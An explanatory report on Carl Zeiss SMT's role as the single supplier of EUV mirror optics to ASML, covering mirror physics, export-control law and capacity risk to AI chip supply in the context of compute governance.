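# Carl Zeiss SMT as a single-source chokepoint in AI chip supply

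## What Zeiss SMT makes and why it is called a chokepoint

Carl Zeiss SMT (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology) is a German company in Oberkochen that makes the optics inside the machines that print computer chips. Its most advanced products are mirrors for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints chip patterns with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Zeiss delivers these mirrors to ASML, the Dutch company that builds every EUV scanner on the market. A scanner projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. ASML sells most of its scanners to three chipmakers: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. TSMC makes the large majority of advanced AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI systems, to designs by Nvidia and others.

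The chain therefore runs from mirror to scanner to chip factory to AI accelerator. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), states that all of today's most advanced AI chips contain semiconductors made with EUV. It also states that each EUV machine depends on 5,000 suppliers and 100,000 parts, and that ASML reportedly makes only 15 percent of the parts itself. Losing a typical supplier would be a nuisance, but analysts who call the optics a chokepoint think that losing Zeiss would be far worse, mostly because of the physics of the mirrors.

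### Why EUV needs mirrors

Lithography resembles photographic printing. Light picks up a circuit pattern from a mask, and optics project a shrunken image of it onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. The smallest printable feature follows from the Rayleigh criterion, as ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics collect and focus, and k₁ covers everything else in the process. Chipmakers can print smaller features by shortening the wavelength or by raising NA with larger optics. EUV machines cut the wavelength from the 193 nanometres of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines to 13.5. The newer High-NA EUV machines also raise NA from 0.33 to 0.55, which shrinks the smallest feature by 40 percent.

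EUV scanners focus light with mirrors instead of the lenses used in DUV scanners, because glass absorbs EUV light. Air absorbs it too, so the beam has to travel in a vacuum. Ordinary mirrors reflect too little EUV light to work. Light reflects where it crosses between materials of different refractive index, and at wavelengths below about 50 nanometres every material has an index close to 1, according to the optics society SPIE. *Investigation of 3D Patterns on EUV Masks by Means of Scatterometry* (2011) used an index of about 0.92 for molybdenum and 1.01 for silicon in its simulations of an EUV mask. With those values, a boundary between the two materials reflects about 0.2 percent of the light that hits it head-on (the difference between the indices divided by their sum, then squared).

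A multilayer mirror raises reflectivity from 0.2 percent to about 70 percent by combining reflections from many repeated layers. Its coating alternates molybdenum and silicon, and each pair of layers is half a wavelength thick, or a little under 7 nanometres. Light reflected one pair deeper travels one extra wavelength, down and back, so it returns in step with the light from above. The amplitudes of waves in step add, and brightness is proportional to the square of amplitude, so ten equal reflections would return a hundred times the light of one. Absorption eventually stops the growth because each deeper pair receives less light. Zeiss's mirrors have more than 100 layers, according to Freebody's *In Semiconductor Manufacturing and Beyond, Extreme-Ultraviolet Extends Its Reach*.

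The coating also determined the wavelength the industry uses for EUV. Don McDaniel of Energetiq, which makes light sources, told Freebody that the available lasers had determined each earlier reduction in wavelength. For EUV, the choice depended on the optics, because only a few pairs of elements make a good enough mirror. Engineers then had to find a light source to match.

The first difficulty in making such a mirror is getting its shape right. A dent one nanometre deep lengthens the light's path by two nanometres, which is 15 percent of an EUV wavelength but only 1 percent of a DUV one. Hacker writes in *How ASML took over the world* that on a mirror enlarged to the size of Germany, the flaws would measure millimetres.

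The coatings must also match from mirror to mirror. A molybdenum-silicon stack reflects only a narrow band, about 2 percent of the wavelength according to *Cavity-based compact light source for extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2025), so mirrors tuned to slightly different wavelengths would each lose some of the light the others reflect. In slides from 2011, Carl Zeiss SMT reported meeting its own matching tolerance of 0.2 percent. On a 7-nanometre layer pair, that is about 14 picometres, a small fraction of the width of an atom.

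Polishing a surface accurately requires measuring its shape, so Zeiss also had to develop its own interferometers, which measure surfaces using the interference of light. Their results are reproducible to 46 picometres. Automated polishing replaced polishing by hand. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, says in *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) that the larger optics for High-NA required a completely new way of manufacturing and measuring.

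The finished mirrors go into a system that must hold them still. Zeiss says this system has more than 35,000 parts, weighs 3.5 tonnes and consists of two modules. The illumination system gathers light from a tin plasma and spreads it evenly over the mask, and the projection optics carry the image from the mask to the wafer. To illustrate the positioning accuracy, Zeiss says one of these mirrors could steer a laser beam onto a golf ball on the Moon.

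### How much light survives

Even a mirror of 70 percent reflectivity wastes nearly a third of the light, and the beam meets many of them. Take eleven reflections: four between the plasma and the mask, one at the mask (itself a multilayer mirror) and six in the projection optics. The share that reaches the wafer is

0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percent.

Each mirror in an EUV projection system reflects at most 70 percent of the light that hits it, according to Laser Focus World's *Multilayer mirrors enable next-generation EUV lithography*. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026) gives 70 percent as the typical value for a standard coating of 50 layer pairs, and Carl Zeiss SMT reported 68.5 percent in 2005 for a coating with a protective cap. At 70 percent per mirror, the six projection mirrors in EUV machines before High-NA pass about 12 percent of the light (0.7⁶),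 which matches Laser Focus World's figure for such a system.

The count of eleven mirrors is less certain, because the number before the mask depends on the illuminator's design. The 2 percent figure is probably too high. Laser Focus World puts the total below 1 percent, including the illuminator and mask, and All About Industries' *New approach for EUV lithography* says about 1 percent. Slightly lower reflectivity could account for the difference, since eleven mirrors that each reflect 66 percent of the light would pass 1 percent.

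The exponent matters more to the chokepoint argument than the exact total, because it turns a small shortfall in each mirror into a large loss of light. If a rival firm made mirrors with 65 percent reflectivity instead of 70, eleven of them would pass 0.9 percent of the light, less than half as much as before. When light is the bottleneck, the scanner must then move the wafer more slowly so that the chemicals receive their dose, and the factory gets fewer wafers per hour. ASML spent years raising its light source to the 250 watts that allowed 125 wafers an hour, so a chipmaker could hardly ignore a loss of that size.

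### Zeiss and ASML

ASML has used Zeiss optics in all its lithography systems since the late 1980s. Zeiss's *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025) begins its account of EUV with a 1995 workshop in Oberkochen, where chipmakers and research institutes discussed a technology that most of the field thought unworkable. In 1998 ASML formed a European research consortium, EUCLIDES, with Zeiss and the light-source supplier Oxford Instruments. Zeiss built optics for a small test field in 1999 and full-field optics in 2006, then delivered the first standard production set in 2012. It has since supplied ASML with more than 300 sets.

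ASML at first expected optics to be the hardest part of EUV. Benschop recalls that the research gained traction once Zeiss showed it could make the mirrors, and that the light source was then the main obstacle for years.

In EUV, ASML and Zeiss depend on each other. ASML has no other supplier of these optical systems, and Zeiss describes them as unique to ASML, so no other scanner maker can buy them. Jeannine Rapp of Zeiss SMT told Freebody that the machines the two companies developed together account for 100 percent of the EUV market.

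ASML also owns 24.9 percent of Carl Zeiss SMT, which it bought for €1 billion in cash under a deal announced in November 2016. ASML promised another €220 million or so for research and development over six years, and about €540 million for capital spending and other supply chain investment, mainly to develop High-NA optics. Carl Zeiss AG kept the other 75.1 percent and is itself wholly owned by the Carl Zeiss Foundation, which exists to promote science. ASML therefore has a strong interest in the company's health but does not control it. Because the factories and the majority owner are German, the German government decides first on exports of the mirrors, while the Dutch government decides on exports of finished scanners.

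### Three tests for a chokepoint

In the strict sense, an input is a chokepoint if production can't do without it, only one or a few suppliers can provide it, and developing a replacement would take a long time. The third condition matters because a monopoly that a competitor could break within a year gives nobody much power. People also use the word more loosely, sometimes for any market with a dominant firm.

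The optics pass the first test for an EUV scanner, which cannot form an image without mirrors. The answer is less absolute for an AI chip. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in a footnote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV, with a significant loss of efficiency. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has already made seven-nanometre chips on DUV machines. The mirrors are therefore necessary for the most efficient way of making advanced chips, a slightly weaker claim than the one usually made for them.

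VerWey's paper has the most specific evidence on the number of suppliers. Its table of known suppliers for EUV subcomponents lists two firms under mirrors, Zeiss and Berliner Glas, a German company that ASML owns. This is compatible with Zeiss being the sole supplier of the illumination and projection optics, because the table does not distinguish between kinds of mirror, and ASML and Zeiss name only Zeiss as the source of those optics. Berliner Glas, which the table also lists under wafer handling, most likely makes other reflective parts of the machine. Even if it did more, an ASML subsidiary would not give a rival scanner maker an alternative supplier.

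The time needed for a replacement is harder to judge. Zeiss took 17 years from the Oberkochen workshop to the first production optics. A newcomer might be quicker because it would know that EUV optics can be made and which materials work. But Zeiss began as an established maker of lithography optics with a committed customer, and most newcomers would have neither advantage. Nikon had long experience in lithography and still gave up. It noted in its 2013 annual report that its EUV work had not gone to plan, and according to Hacker, it never mentioned EUV in later reports. Money and a lack of customers had as much to do with Nikon's exit as optics did, so the exit shows that the whole undertaking is difficult, but not how difficult the mirrors alone are.

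None of this makes Zeiss irreplaceable, since other organisations have made EUV optics. VerWey's history mentions American work in the 1990s at Sandia National Laboratories, AT&T Bell Labs, Tropel and Silicon Valley Group, and Japanese work at NTT, Hitachi and Nikon. In 2005 Zeiss reported that it and FOM, a Dutch research institute, had coated the mirrors for the first test machine. The others could not produce whole systems year after year at the quality a chip factory needs.

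A change of design could also lower the bar. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* proposes projection optics with two mirrors in place of six, which in its model would keep 51 to 60 percent of the light leaving the mask in the useful beam. The calculation leaves out roughness and fabrication errors, and nobody has built the machine. With only two reflections, though, a mediocre coating would cost far less light than it does today. (Someone would still have to make the two mirrors, and Zeiss would be an obvious candidate.)

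So the answer to the third test depends on the time frame. It seems that no one could replace Zeiss within two or three years. That is much less clear over fifteen years if a government funds the work regardless of profit, and Chinese institutes are already working on their own EUV optics.

### Why compute governance cares about concentration

AI policy comes into this through compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting that power. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because of four properties:

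- **Detectability:** training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in large, power-hungry data centres, which are hard to hide.
- **Excludability:** whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- **Quantifiability:** a regulator can count chips and measure their performance.
- **Supply chain concentration:** a very small number of firms dominate several steps in making the chips.

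Concentration strengthens the other three. A regulator who wants to know where the chips are, or to keep them from someone, has an easier task with one manufacturer than with fifty. Sastry and colleagues compare this with nuclear controls, where between 6 and 59 manufacturers produce each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees. Some steps in the compute supply chain have only one manufacturer. They add that supply is slow to expand and that the concentration could change over time.

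Their passage on concentration names TSMC and its supplier ASML but none of ASML's own suppliers, and the paper's text never mentions Zeiss. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin's guide to CSET's online Supply Chain Explorer, doesn't mention Zeiss either. Lin uses the Explorer, an interactive map of the inputs to chipmaking with data from around 2021, to find chokepoints missing from the headlines, such as wafer-bonding tools from Austria and resist-processing tools from Japan. She names ASML as the only builder of EUV scanners but does not discuss their optics. The inputs she covers are mostly things that chip designers or chip factories buy, and chip factories do not buy scanner mirrors.

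For many purposes, an analysis of the supply chain can reasonably stop at ASML. If every set of EUV optics goes into an ASML scanner, a government that controls the scanners also controls the mirrors. Zeiss matters separately when someone tries to build a scanner without ASML, or when a government is deciding whether to control parts as well as machines, an option Saif Khan of CSET considered in 2021.

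The four properties apply only partly to the optics. A set of EUV optics is heavy, countable and easy to withhold, and the number of sets delivered limits the number of scanners in the world. But the optics are used to make chips for many purposes. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022, by number. The AI share has grown since, but the same scanners still print processors for phones and laptops, so a government that withheld the optics would hold up those chips too.

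## The case that control of the optics gives leverage over AI chips

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a CSET policy brief, makes the fullest case for controlling EUV optics, as one part of a larger plan. Khan proposes that the United States and its allies keep China dependent on imported advanced chips, then use their position as sellers to restrict dangerous uses. They would refuse chips to the Chinese military and to projects such as AI-enabled surveillance or nuclear weapons design, but keep selling to ordinary Chinese businesses.

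A ban on selling chips to a military laboratory achieves little if the laboratory can buy similar ones from a factory in Shanghai. Khan thought the United States and its allies could hold back such factories because they run on foreign machines. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) estimated that the United States and its allies contributed 92 percent of the value of the world's chip supply chain, and China 6 percent. Chinese subsidies were not closing the gap in machinery. Of an initial $12.7 billion, 65 percent went to chip factories and only 8 percent to makers of equipment and materials.

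Khan considered lithography the most precise place to intervene. A scanner suits a narrow range of chip generations, while some other chipmaking tools serve many, so a government can choose how advanced a factory to allow. Without the scanner, a factory also has little reason to buy the accompanying etching and deposition tools.

His historical evidence is a 1986 assessment in which the CIA estimated that without Western technology the Soviet Union's lag in chips, then eight to nine years, would have grown by another decade. That scenario is hypothetical, because the Soviet Union acquired more than 3,000 pieces of Western equipment, enough for 24 factories. Smuggling an EUV scanner would be much harder, because it fills a room, breaks easily and needs ASML's staff to install it, and ASML has never shipped one to China.

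### Where Zeiss comes in

Khan's option 1A is for the Netherlands and Japan to control exports of advanced scanners, and for the United States and Germany to ensure that the light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers used in EUV scanners need a licence for export to China. He explains in one sentence that such controls would make it harder for Chinese firms to produce EUV scanners.

Khan names Zeiss only in an endnote, as the German supplier of ASML's mirrors, alongside ASML's American subsidiary Cymer for light sources and the German firm TRUMPF for lasers. In an appendix, Khan lists the smallest group of countries that could control each chokepoint, and for EUV scanners that is the Netherlands alone. Control of the mirrors would therefore matter only if a Chinese firm tried to build its own scanner or the Dutch government declined to act.

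In 2021 Khan expected little from controls on EUV alone. He estimated that if the allies blocked only chips of 5 nanometres and below, where EUV becomes necessary, the best chips China could still make would cost less than twice as much as state-of-the-art chips. They would cost five times as much if the allies blocked chips of 16 nanometres and below, and thirteen times as much if the threshold were 28 nanometres. He therefore wanted controls on immersion DUV scanners as well, and called the EUV-only threshold a fallback.

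The EUV part of the plan has probably become more valuable since then, because leading chips have moved well past 5 nanometres. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts China's 2026 AI chip output at only 1 to 2 percent of US companies' output and calls EUV a major bottleneck. The figure reflects all the equipment controls together, so it doesn't show how much the lack of EUV scanners contributes, let alone the lack of mirrors.

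### Stopping a rival scanner

Khan considers a chokepoint more robust if the item is tangible and hard to copy, expensive, dependent on unwritten know-how, and available from few suppliers. EUV optics meet all of these criteria, so by his standards they are a good thing to control.

A German export control on complete EUV optical systems would change little today, because Zeiss supplies them only to ASML and the Dutch government keeps ASML's EUV scanners out of China. The control would make Zeiss's refusal to supply others more durable, since its exclusivity with ASML is a commercial arrangement rather than a law and could in principle lapse. But ASML is unlikely to let a company it partly owns equip a competitor.

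The objection is weaker for anything less than a complete system. Someone trying to build EUV optics would gain from a single finished mirror to study, a coating machine, an interferometer or an engineer who knows why earlier attempts failed. ASML's exclusive supply of finished optics does not cover those. Khan wanted controls on technical data as well as goods, and cited former ASML employees who transferred intellectual property to XTAL, a Chinese lithography firm. A control aimed at preventing a rival scanner would therefore have most of its effect by restricting parts, tools and knowledge.

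### If the Netherlands will not act

Khan worried that the Dutch government might not apply strict controls. He suggested in another endnote that if it did not, the United States, Germany or both could control re-exports of EUV scanners (shipments from the Netherlands to a third country) through controls on the components inside them.

Germany would find it hard to use the mirrors to block scanner sales to a particular country. If ASML wanted to sell ten scanners to China and Germany objected, ASML could install the next ten sets of optics in those machines and promise Germany that some later sets would go to Taiwan. Germany would need a binding commitment about every scanner, and it would have to enforce it by stopping deliveries to ASML.

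If Germany cut off Zeiss's optics, ASML could not build scanners for TSMC, Samsung or Intel. A report on chipmaking tools by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party quotes ASML's warning to investors that without Zeiss "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". A cutoff would mainly hurt Germany's allies, so a threat to impose one is hard to believe. The threat might still have some influence in private, because the Dutch government could not be certain that Germany was bluffing.

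The Netherlands has blocked exports of EUV scanners to China since 2019. The current dispute is about immersion DUV scanners, some of which ASML still sells there. Zeiss also supplies the optics for these scanners, so the same argument and the same difficulty apply to them.

### What the law allows

The legal position depends on whether a mirror is going straight to China or to ASML's factory in the Netherlands.

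Controls on direct exports start from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on lists of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) that should need an export licence. Its entry for chipmaking equipment, 3.B.1, covers "specially designed components" of EUV tools, as does entry 3B001 on the US control list. Khan asked governments to interpret the phrase as covering light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers. This seems a natural reading, since Zeiss makes each mirror for one position in one kind of scanner. It also avoids adding a new entry, which would require the consent of every member, including Russia.

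Allen and Goldston (2025) explain in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* that the EU's Dual-Use Regulation copies the Wassenaar items into its Annex I, and that German law requires a licence from the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) to export anything in that annex. So if the mirrors count as specially designed components, Zeiss already needs BAFA's permission to send one to China.

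If the optics are not on the EU control list, Germany can still act alone. Article 9 of the EU regulation allows a member state to control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and section 4 of Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act allows restrictions that protect essential security interests. In July 2024 Germany added wafer-inspection and dry-etching equipment to its national list without waiting for agreement under the Wassenaar Arrangement. German officials told Allen and Goldston that their controls apply in principle to all countries, and that singling one out requires sanctions. The Dutch rules also apply to all countries, yet the Netherlands has refused EUV licences for China.

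Germany has been unwilling to restrict Zeiss's exports to China. Allen and Goldston cite a March 2024 Bloomberg report that senior US officials had asked Germany to block shipments of Zeiss optical components to China, and that the German government was reluctant. Since China has no EUV scanners, the request probably concerned parts for other machines or was meant to rule out future sales.

Germany probably cannot require a licence for optics sent to the Netherlands, because the EU is a single market. The regulation requires licences between member states for the especially sensitive goods in its Annex IV, which include stealth, missile and nuclear technology but not lithography. Article 11 lets a member state require a licence for other listed goods that it knows will leave the EU, but only if they will not be processed in the receiving country first. ASML builds the optics into a scanner,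 which almost certainly counts as processing. German officials also told Allen and Goldston that EU members are effectively exempt from Germany's national controls.

EU export-control law gives Germany no ordinary way to withhold optics from ASML. Germany could try to invoke its essential security interests, but it would then have to justify a trade barrier against another member state.

The United States can separately use the de minimis rule, which extends its export controls to foreign-made goods containing more than a set share of controlled US content. In 2021 the threshold for chips going to China was 25 percent or zero, depending on the chip. Khan's endnote treats light sources and mirrors alike, but only Cymer's light source gives the United States a claim to a scanner under this rule. A German mirror does not help the scanner reach the threshold, and if anything its high price lowers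 the American share of the total.

US law has also changed since Khan wrote. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can control foreign-made goods produced with US technology. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any US-origin chips, counting a chip as US-origin if US machines helped make it. Allen and Goldston conclude that this definition covers effectively every chip on earth. A scanner contains many chips, so the United States can claim control over the whole machine without basing the claim on its mirrors. It has exempted exports from the Netherlands so far, but it could withdraw the exemption. Neither Germany nor any other ally that Allen and Goldston examined has an equivalent power.

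### Component controls in 2025 and 2026

Later proposals took up Khan's interest in components but said little about optics. The House Select Committee said the most about them. In its report, it names Carl Zeiss SMT as ASML's sole optics supplier and adds that Chinese toolmakers, lacking optics of that quality, have sought novel but less efficient solutions. The committee recommends restricting exports to China of components important for making chip tools. It does not list optics among them, but recommends that the US Commerce Department ask industry every year which components are crucial.

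In *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told a House subcommittee in November 2025 that US and allied firms could still sell China some subcomponents, even of EUV machines. He proposed diplomacy first and the foreign direct product rule if diplomacy failed. He did not say which subcomponents he meant or mention Zeiss or optics, so his testimony is evidence of a gap in the controls but not of one at Zeiss. The IAPS explainer does not mention Zeiss or optics either and makes no specific proposal about components, though it notes that US rules already restrict exports meant for developing chipmaking equipment.

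The proposal with the most legal force is the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, which members of the US House introduced on 2 April 2026 as H.R. 8170. It would give allied governments 150 days, extendable once by 90 days, to match US controls on chipmaking equipment. After that, US agencies would have to impose the controls themselves, either by claiming jurisdiction over the foreign equipment directly or by restricting the use of essential components already under US jurisdiction. The second method is close to the one in Khan's endnote.

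The bill's definitions probably cover Zeiss's optics, although it names neither Zeiss nor optics. They cover equipment "or a component therefor" and presumptively include every component specified in entry 3B001. The bill defines an allied supplier country as any country that produces covered equipment and is not on its list of adversaries. If Zeiss's optics count, Germany would therefore face the same deadline as the Netherlands.

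The US claim would be easier to make for a complete projection system than for a bare mirror. The bill applies to items that are or can be brought under US export rules, including those that contain any controlled US content or any chips made with US technology. A complete projection system presumably contains such chips, since it has thousands of parts for sensing and moving the mirrors. A bare mirror has no chips, so a claim on it would have to rest on some US technology, software or material used to make it.

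The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Senate's version is the same in substance but puts more emphasis on positive incentives for allies. In late November, the Chinese news report *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (快科技, 2026) said that supporters planned to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act and that its text was still under negotiation.

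The Dutch government strongly objects to the US attempt to curb ASML's exports, saying that partners should not treat each other this way (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ChinaTalk cites a precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered US companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and the administration withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act would cause less of a rupture, partly because the allies have had years of negotiation to prepare for it. The confrontation would still be serious, and it would be over machines that the United States can already subject to export controls without using the optics.

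### What an input this distant can govern

Control of the optics can affect who makes advanced chips and how many they make, both of which matter for AI governance. If China cannot build EUV scanners, it has to buy its best chips abroad or make inferior ones at greater cost, so export controls on finished chips have more effect.

The optics are a very coarse way to limit the quantity of chips, though. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, a scanner that exposes 125 wafers an hour without stopping would finish about 55,000 wafers a year. At 60 large AI chips per wafer, that is 3.3 million chips before defects. The real numbers vary, but withholding one set of optics would affect millions of chips, years before a government knew who would buy them.

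Controlling the optics also doesn't show how a chip will be used, since the same mirrors can help make chips that train a medical model or guide a missile. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips, which US rules did not restrict until October 2023. China had no EUV scanners during this time, but DeepSeek did not need one because it could use chips made by others.

Khan's own plan for governing AI relies on other measures. He proposes that sellers of AI chips report who buys them and how many, that governments deny chips to actors who develop or deploy AI unsafely, and that cloud companies vet large purchases of computing power. The cloud rule is necessary because a customer can rent a controlled chip without importing it. Keeping China dependent makes these measures more effective, but governments and companies still have to apply them to individual chips and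 customers.

A government can claim legal power over chips made with its country's equipment. In 2020 the United States began requiring licences for chips made for Huawei anywhere in the world with US equipment or software, and TSMC complied. In principle, Germany could make the same claim over every chip printed using German-made mirrors, but it has no law that would let it do so.

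## The case that the concentration is itself a risk

If Zeiss cannot deliver, every buyer of advanced chips suffers, even if no government meant to withhold the optics. A fire, sabotage, a power failure or a political dispute could stop deliveries suddenly. Even without a disruption, Zeiss could fail to expand as fast as demand for AI chips, which would hold back growth.

### A limit on growth

ASML tells investors in its *Strategic report* for 2025 that its output of lithography systems is "limited by the production capacity" of Carl Zeiss SMT.

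Zeiss has been a bottleneck before. *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that chipmakers ordered more EUV scanners than capacity allowed once the technology was ready for mass production in the 2010s, and again during the pandemic chip boom. The Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips reports that ASML could meet only about half of demand at the peak of that boom, but this figure covers ASML's overall capacity and doesn't show how much of the shortage was due to Zeiss.

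Zeiss has to supply a set of optics for each EUV scanner ASML builds, and ASML plans to increase output quickly. ASML recognised revenue on 48 EUV scanners in 2025 (Frontier | Winston, *Trumpf and the Laser Inside Every EUV Machine*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) puts its 2026 output at roughly 65, not counting High-NA machines. ASML intends to raise that by about 30 percent in 2027 and is considering another 30 percent in 2028, which would mean about 85 scanners and then 110.

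Zeiss broke ground on an expansion at Oberkochen in May 2022. According to ZEISS (2026), the new buildings will open in stages and add about 25,000 square metres in total for production and related work. Staff moved into one of them in July 2026, but it is an office building, so the move doesn't show that Zeiss can make more mirrors yet. Zeiss is also building a factory in Wetzlar with 12,000 square metres of production space, but according to ZEISS (2024), that factory will make DUV lithography systems and other products.

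More floor space also does not speed up work on each mirror. Tom's Hardware notes that Zeiss spends months machining each High-NA mirror and tests it in a purpose-built vacuum chamber that weighs more than 150 tonnes. High-NA projection optics have about seven times the volume and weight of standard ones. As chipmakers adopt High-NA, Zeiss will probably need more capacity to deliver the same number of sets of optics.

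Frank Rohmund, the head of Zeiss SMT, told Bloomberg he is confident that the company can meet demand, as Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026) reported in August. The company says it can expand further if necessary. Rohmund knows Zeiss's production plans better than any outside analyst, but he also has an interest in reassuring a customer.

His claim depends on whose demand he means. Zeiss plans for ASML's orders, and ASML plans for chipmakers' orders. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis argued in a March 2026 podcast interview that each supplier in this chain builds less than its customers want because it doesn't quite believe the AI companies' forecasts. If Patel is right, AI companies could run short of chips even if Zeiss fills every order.

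Patel expected ASML to make a little over 100 EUV scanners a year by the end of the decade, even with a very aggressive expansion. The increases ASML later described in July would take annual output past that number in 2028, if Zeiss can keep up.

### From one set of optics to AI accelerators

A rough calculation shows how much AI compute depends on each set. One set goes into one scanner. Patel estimates that a scanner exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so in a year it makes

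75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures

He also estimates that a wafer of 3-nanometre chips, the kind in Nvidia's newest accelerators, needs 20 EUV exposures. One scanner can therefore do the EUV work for about 30,000 of these wafers a year.

Patel doesn't say how many accelerators come from a wafer, but we can estimate the number from the wafer's size and the maximum die size. A scanner exposes an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, which limits the size of a die (a single piece of silicon). A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 dies of that size after losses at the edge. Nvidia's B200 accelerator combines two dies, so a wafer would yield about 30 such accelerators before defects.

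The scanner's speed is the least certain input, and the table uses two figures for it. ASML gives 230 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800E, its latest standard model. That is three times Patel's figure, which may allow for older machines and for layers that need longer exposures.

| One scanner, one year | At 75 wafers an hour | At 230 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| EUV exposures | 590,000 | 1.8 million |
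| 3-nanometre wafers | 30,000 | 91,000 |
| Two-die accelerators, before defects | 0.9 million | 2.7 million |
| AI data-centre capacity, memory included | 0.3 gigawatts | 0.9 gigawatts |

The accelerator counts are upper bounds because they assume that the scanner prints only accelerator dies, while an AI data centre also needs memory, processors and networking chips. Patel's estimate for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems includes 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips. At 60 dies per wafer, a gigawatt would supply only about 300 watts per die, less than a large AI die draws. Defective dies and supporting chips must therefore take up many of the wafers.

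The last row is probably more reliable because it uses Patel's estimate of about 2 million EUV exposures per gigawatt for all the chips together. At the scanner speed he assumes, making the chips for one gigawatt a year takes about three and a half scanners.

Suppose slow deliveries from Zeiss held ASML to 65 scanners in 2027 instead of 85. If the 20 missing machines had made only AI chips, they could have supported 6 gigawatts of new AI capacity every year, at 0.3 gigawatts each. By comparison, Patel puts OpenAI's total capacity at roughly 2 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The loss to AI would be smaller than 6 gigawatts because some of the machines would have made chips for phones and computers.

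The shortage would also take time to appear. More than a year passes between the delivery of a scanner and the sale of chips from a new production line, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. AI companies might not notice a problem at Oberkochen in 2027 until 2028 or 2029.

### A sudden stop

ASML warns that Zeiss has few factories and that events such as strikes, fires, energy shortages, floods, cyberattacks, blockades and sabotage could interrupt ASML's supplies. Tom's Hardware reports that only Zeiss's plants in Oberkochen and Wetzlar can build the optical columns for ASML's scanners. If Wetzlar works mostly on DUV optics, as the plans for its new factory suggest, a serious fire at Oberkochen could halt all production of EUV optics.

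A political dispute could have the same effect without any physical damage, even if Germany did not decide to withhold the optics. ASML points out that China already restricts exports of certain minerals and that such restrictions could affect ASML's suppliers.

If Zeiss stopped delivering optics, ASML could finish the scanners that already had them. Because a scanner takes around 22 weeks to build, this would keep ASML shipping for a few months at most. ASML is cutting the build time to 15 or 16 weeks, which gets scanners to customers sooner but also means it would run out of unfinished machines sooner.

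Scanners already in chip factories would keep working, so a halt at Zeiss would first stop the growth of chip production rather than production itself. Zeiss would also struggle to make up the lost output, because ASML has sold nearly all the standard EUV scanners it can build in 2027, which leaves little spare capacity.

### Why losing an input is worse than paying more for it

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives an economic reason to worry more about a stop than about a monopolist's prices. If an input makes up a share s of a product's cost and its price rises by a proportion p, the product's cost rises by about

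s × p

When an input that makes up 0.5 percent of a product's cost doubles in price, the product costs only 0.5 percent more to make. But if that input disappears and has no substitute, nobody can make the product at any price.

Akimitsu makes this argument about minerals such as gallium, which is a negligible part of a chip's cost. Whether it applies to optics depends on who is paying. ASML bought €4.41 billion of goods and services from Zeiss SMT and its subsidiaries in 2025, equal to about 13 percent of ASML's sales, so it would notice if the price doubled.

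An AI company would hardly notice if the price of Zeiss's optics doubled. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity costs $50 billion and that the three and a half scanners it requires cost about $1.2 billion, so the scanners equal 2.4 percent of the cost of the capacity. If 13 percent of the spending on scanners goes to Zeiss, the optics account for about 0.3 percent. Doubling their price would add another 0.3 percent to the cost of the first gigawatt, and less to later ones, since the scanners last for years. The AI industry could therefore easily afford to pay Zeiss to keep spare capacity, if someone organised it.

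Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. EUV scanners score 10,000 because ASML is the only maker. Their optics have no separate score. They would also score 10,000, but the index does not show that one monopoly depends on another. If ASML and Zeiss each had an independent 1 percent chance of a long stoppage in a given year, scanner buyers would face a risk of about 2 percent.

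The chain has other single points of failure. Trumpf, for example, is the only supplier of the scanners' lasers (Frontier | Winston). A second mirror maker would therefore remove only part of the risk.

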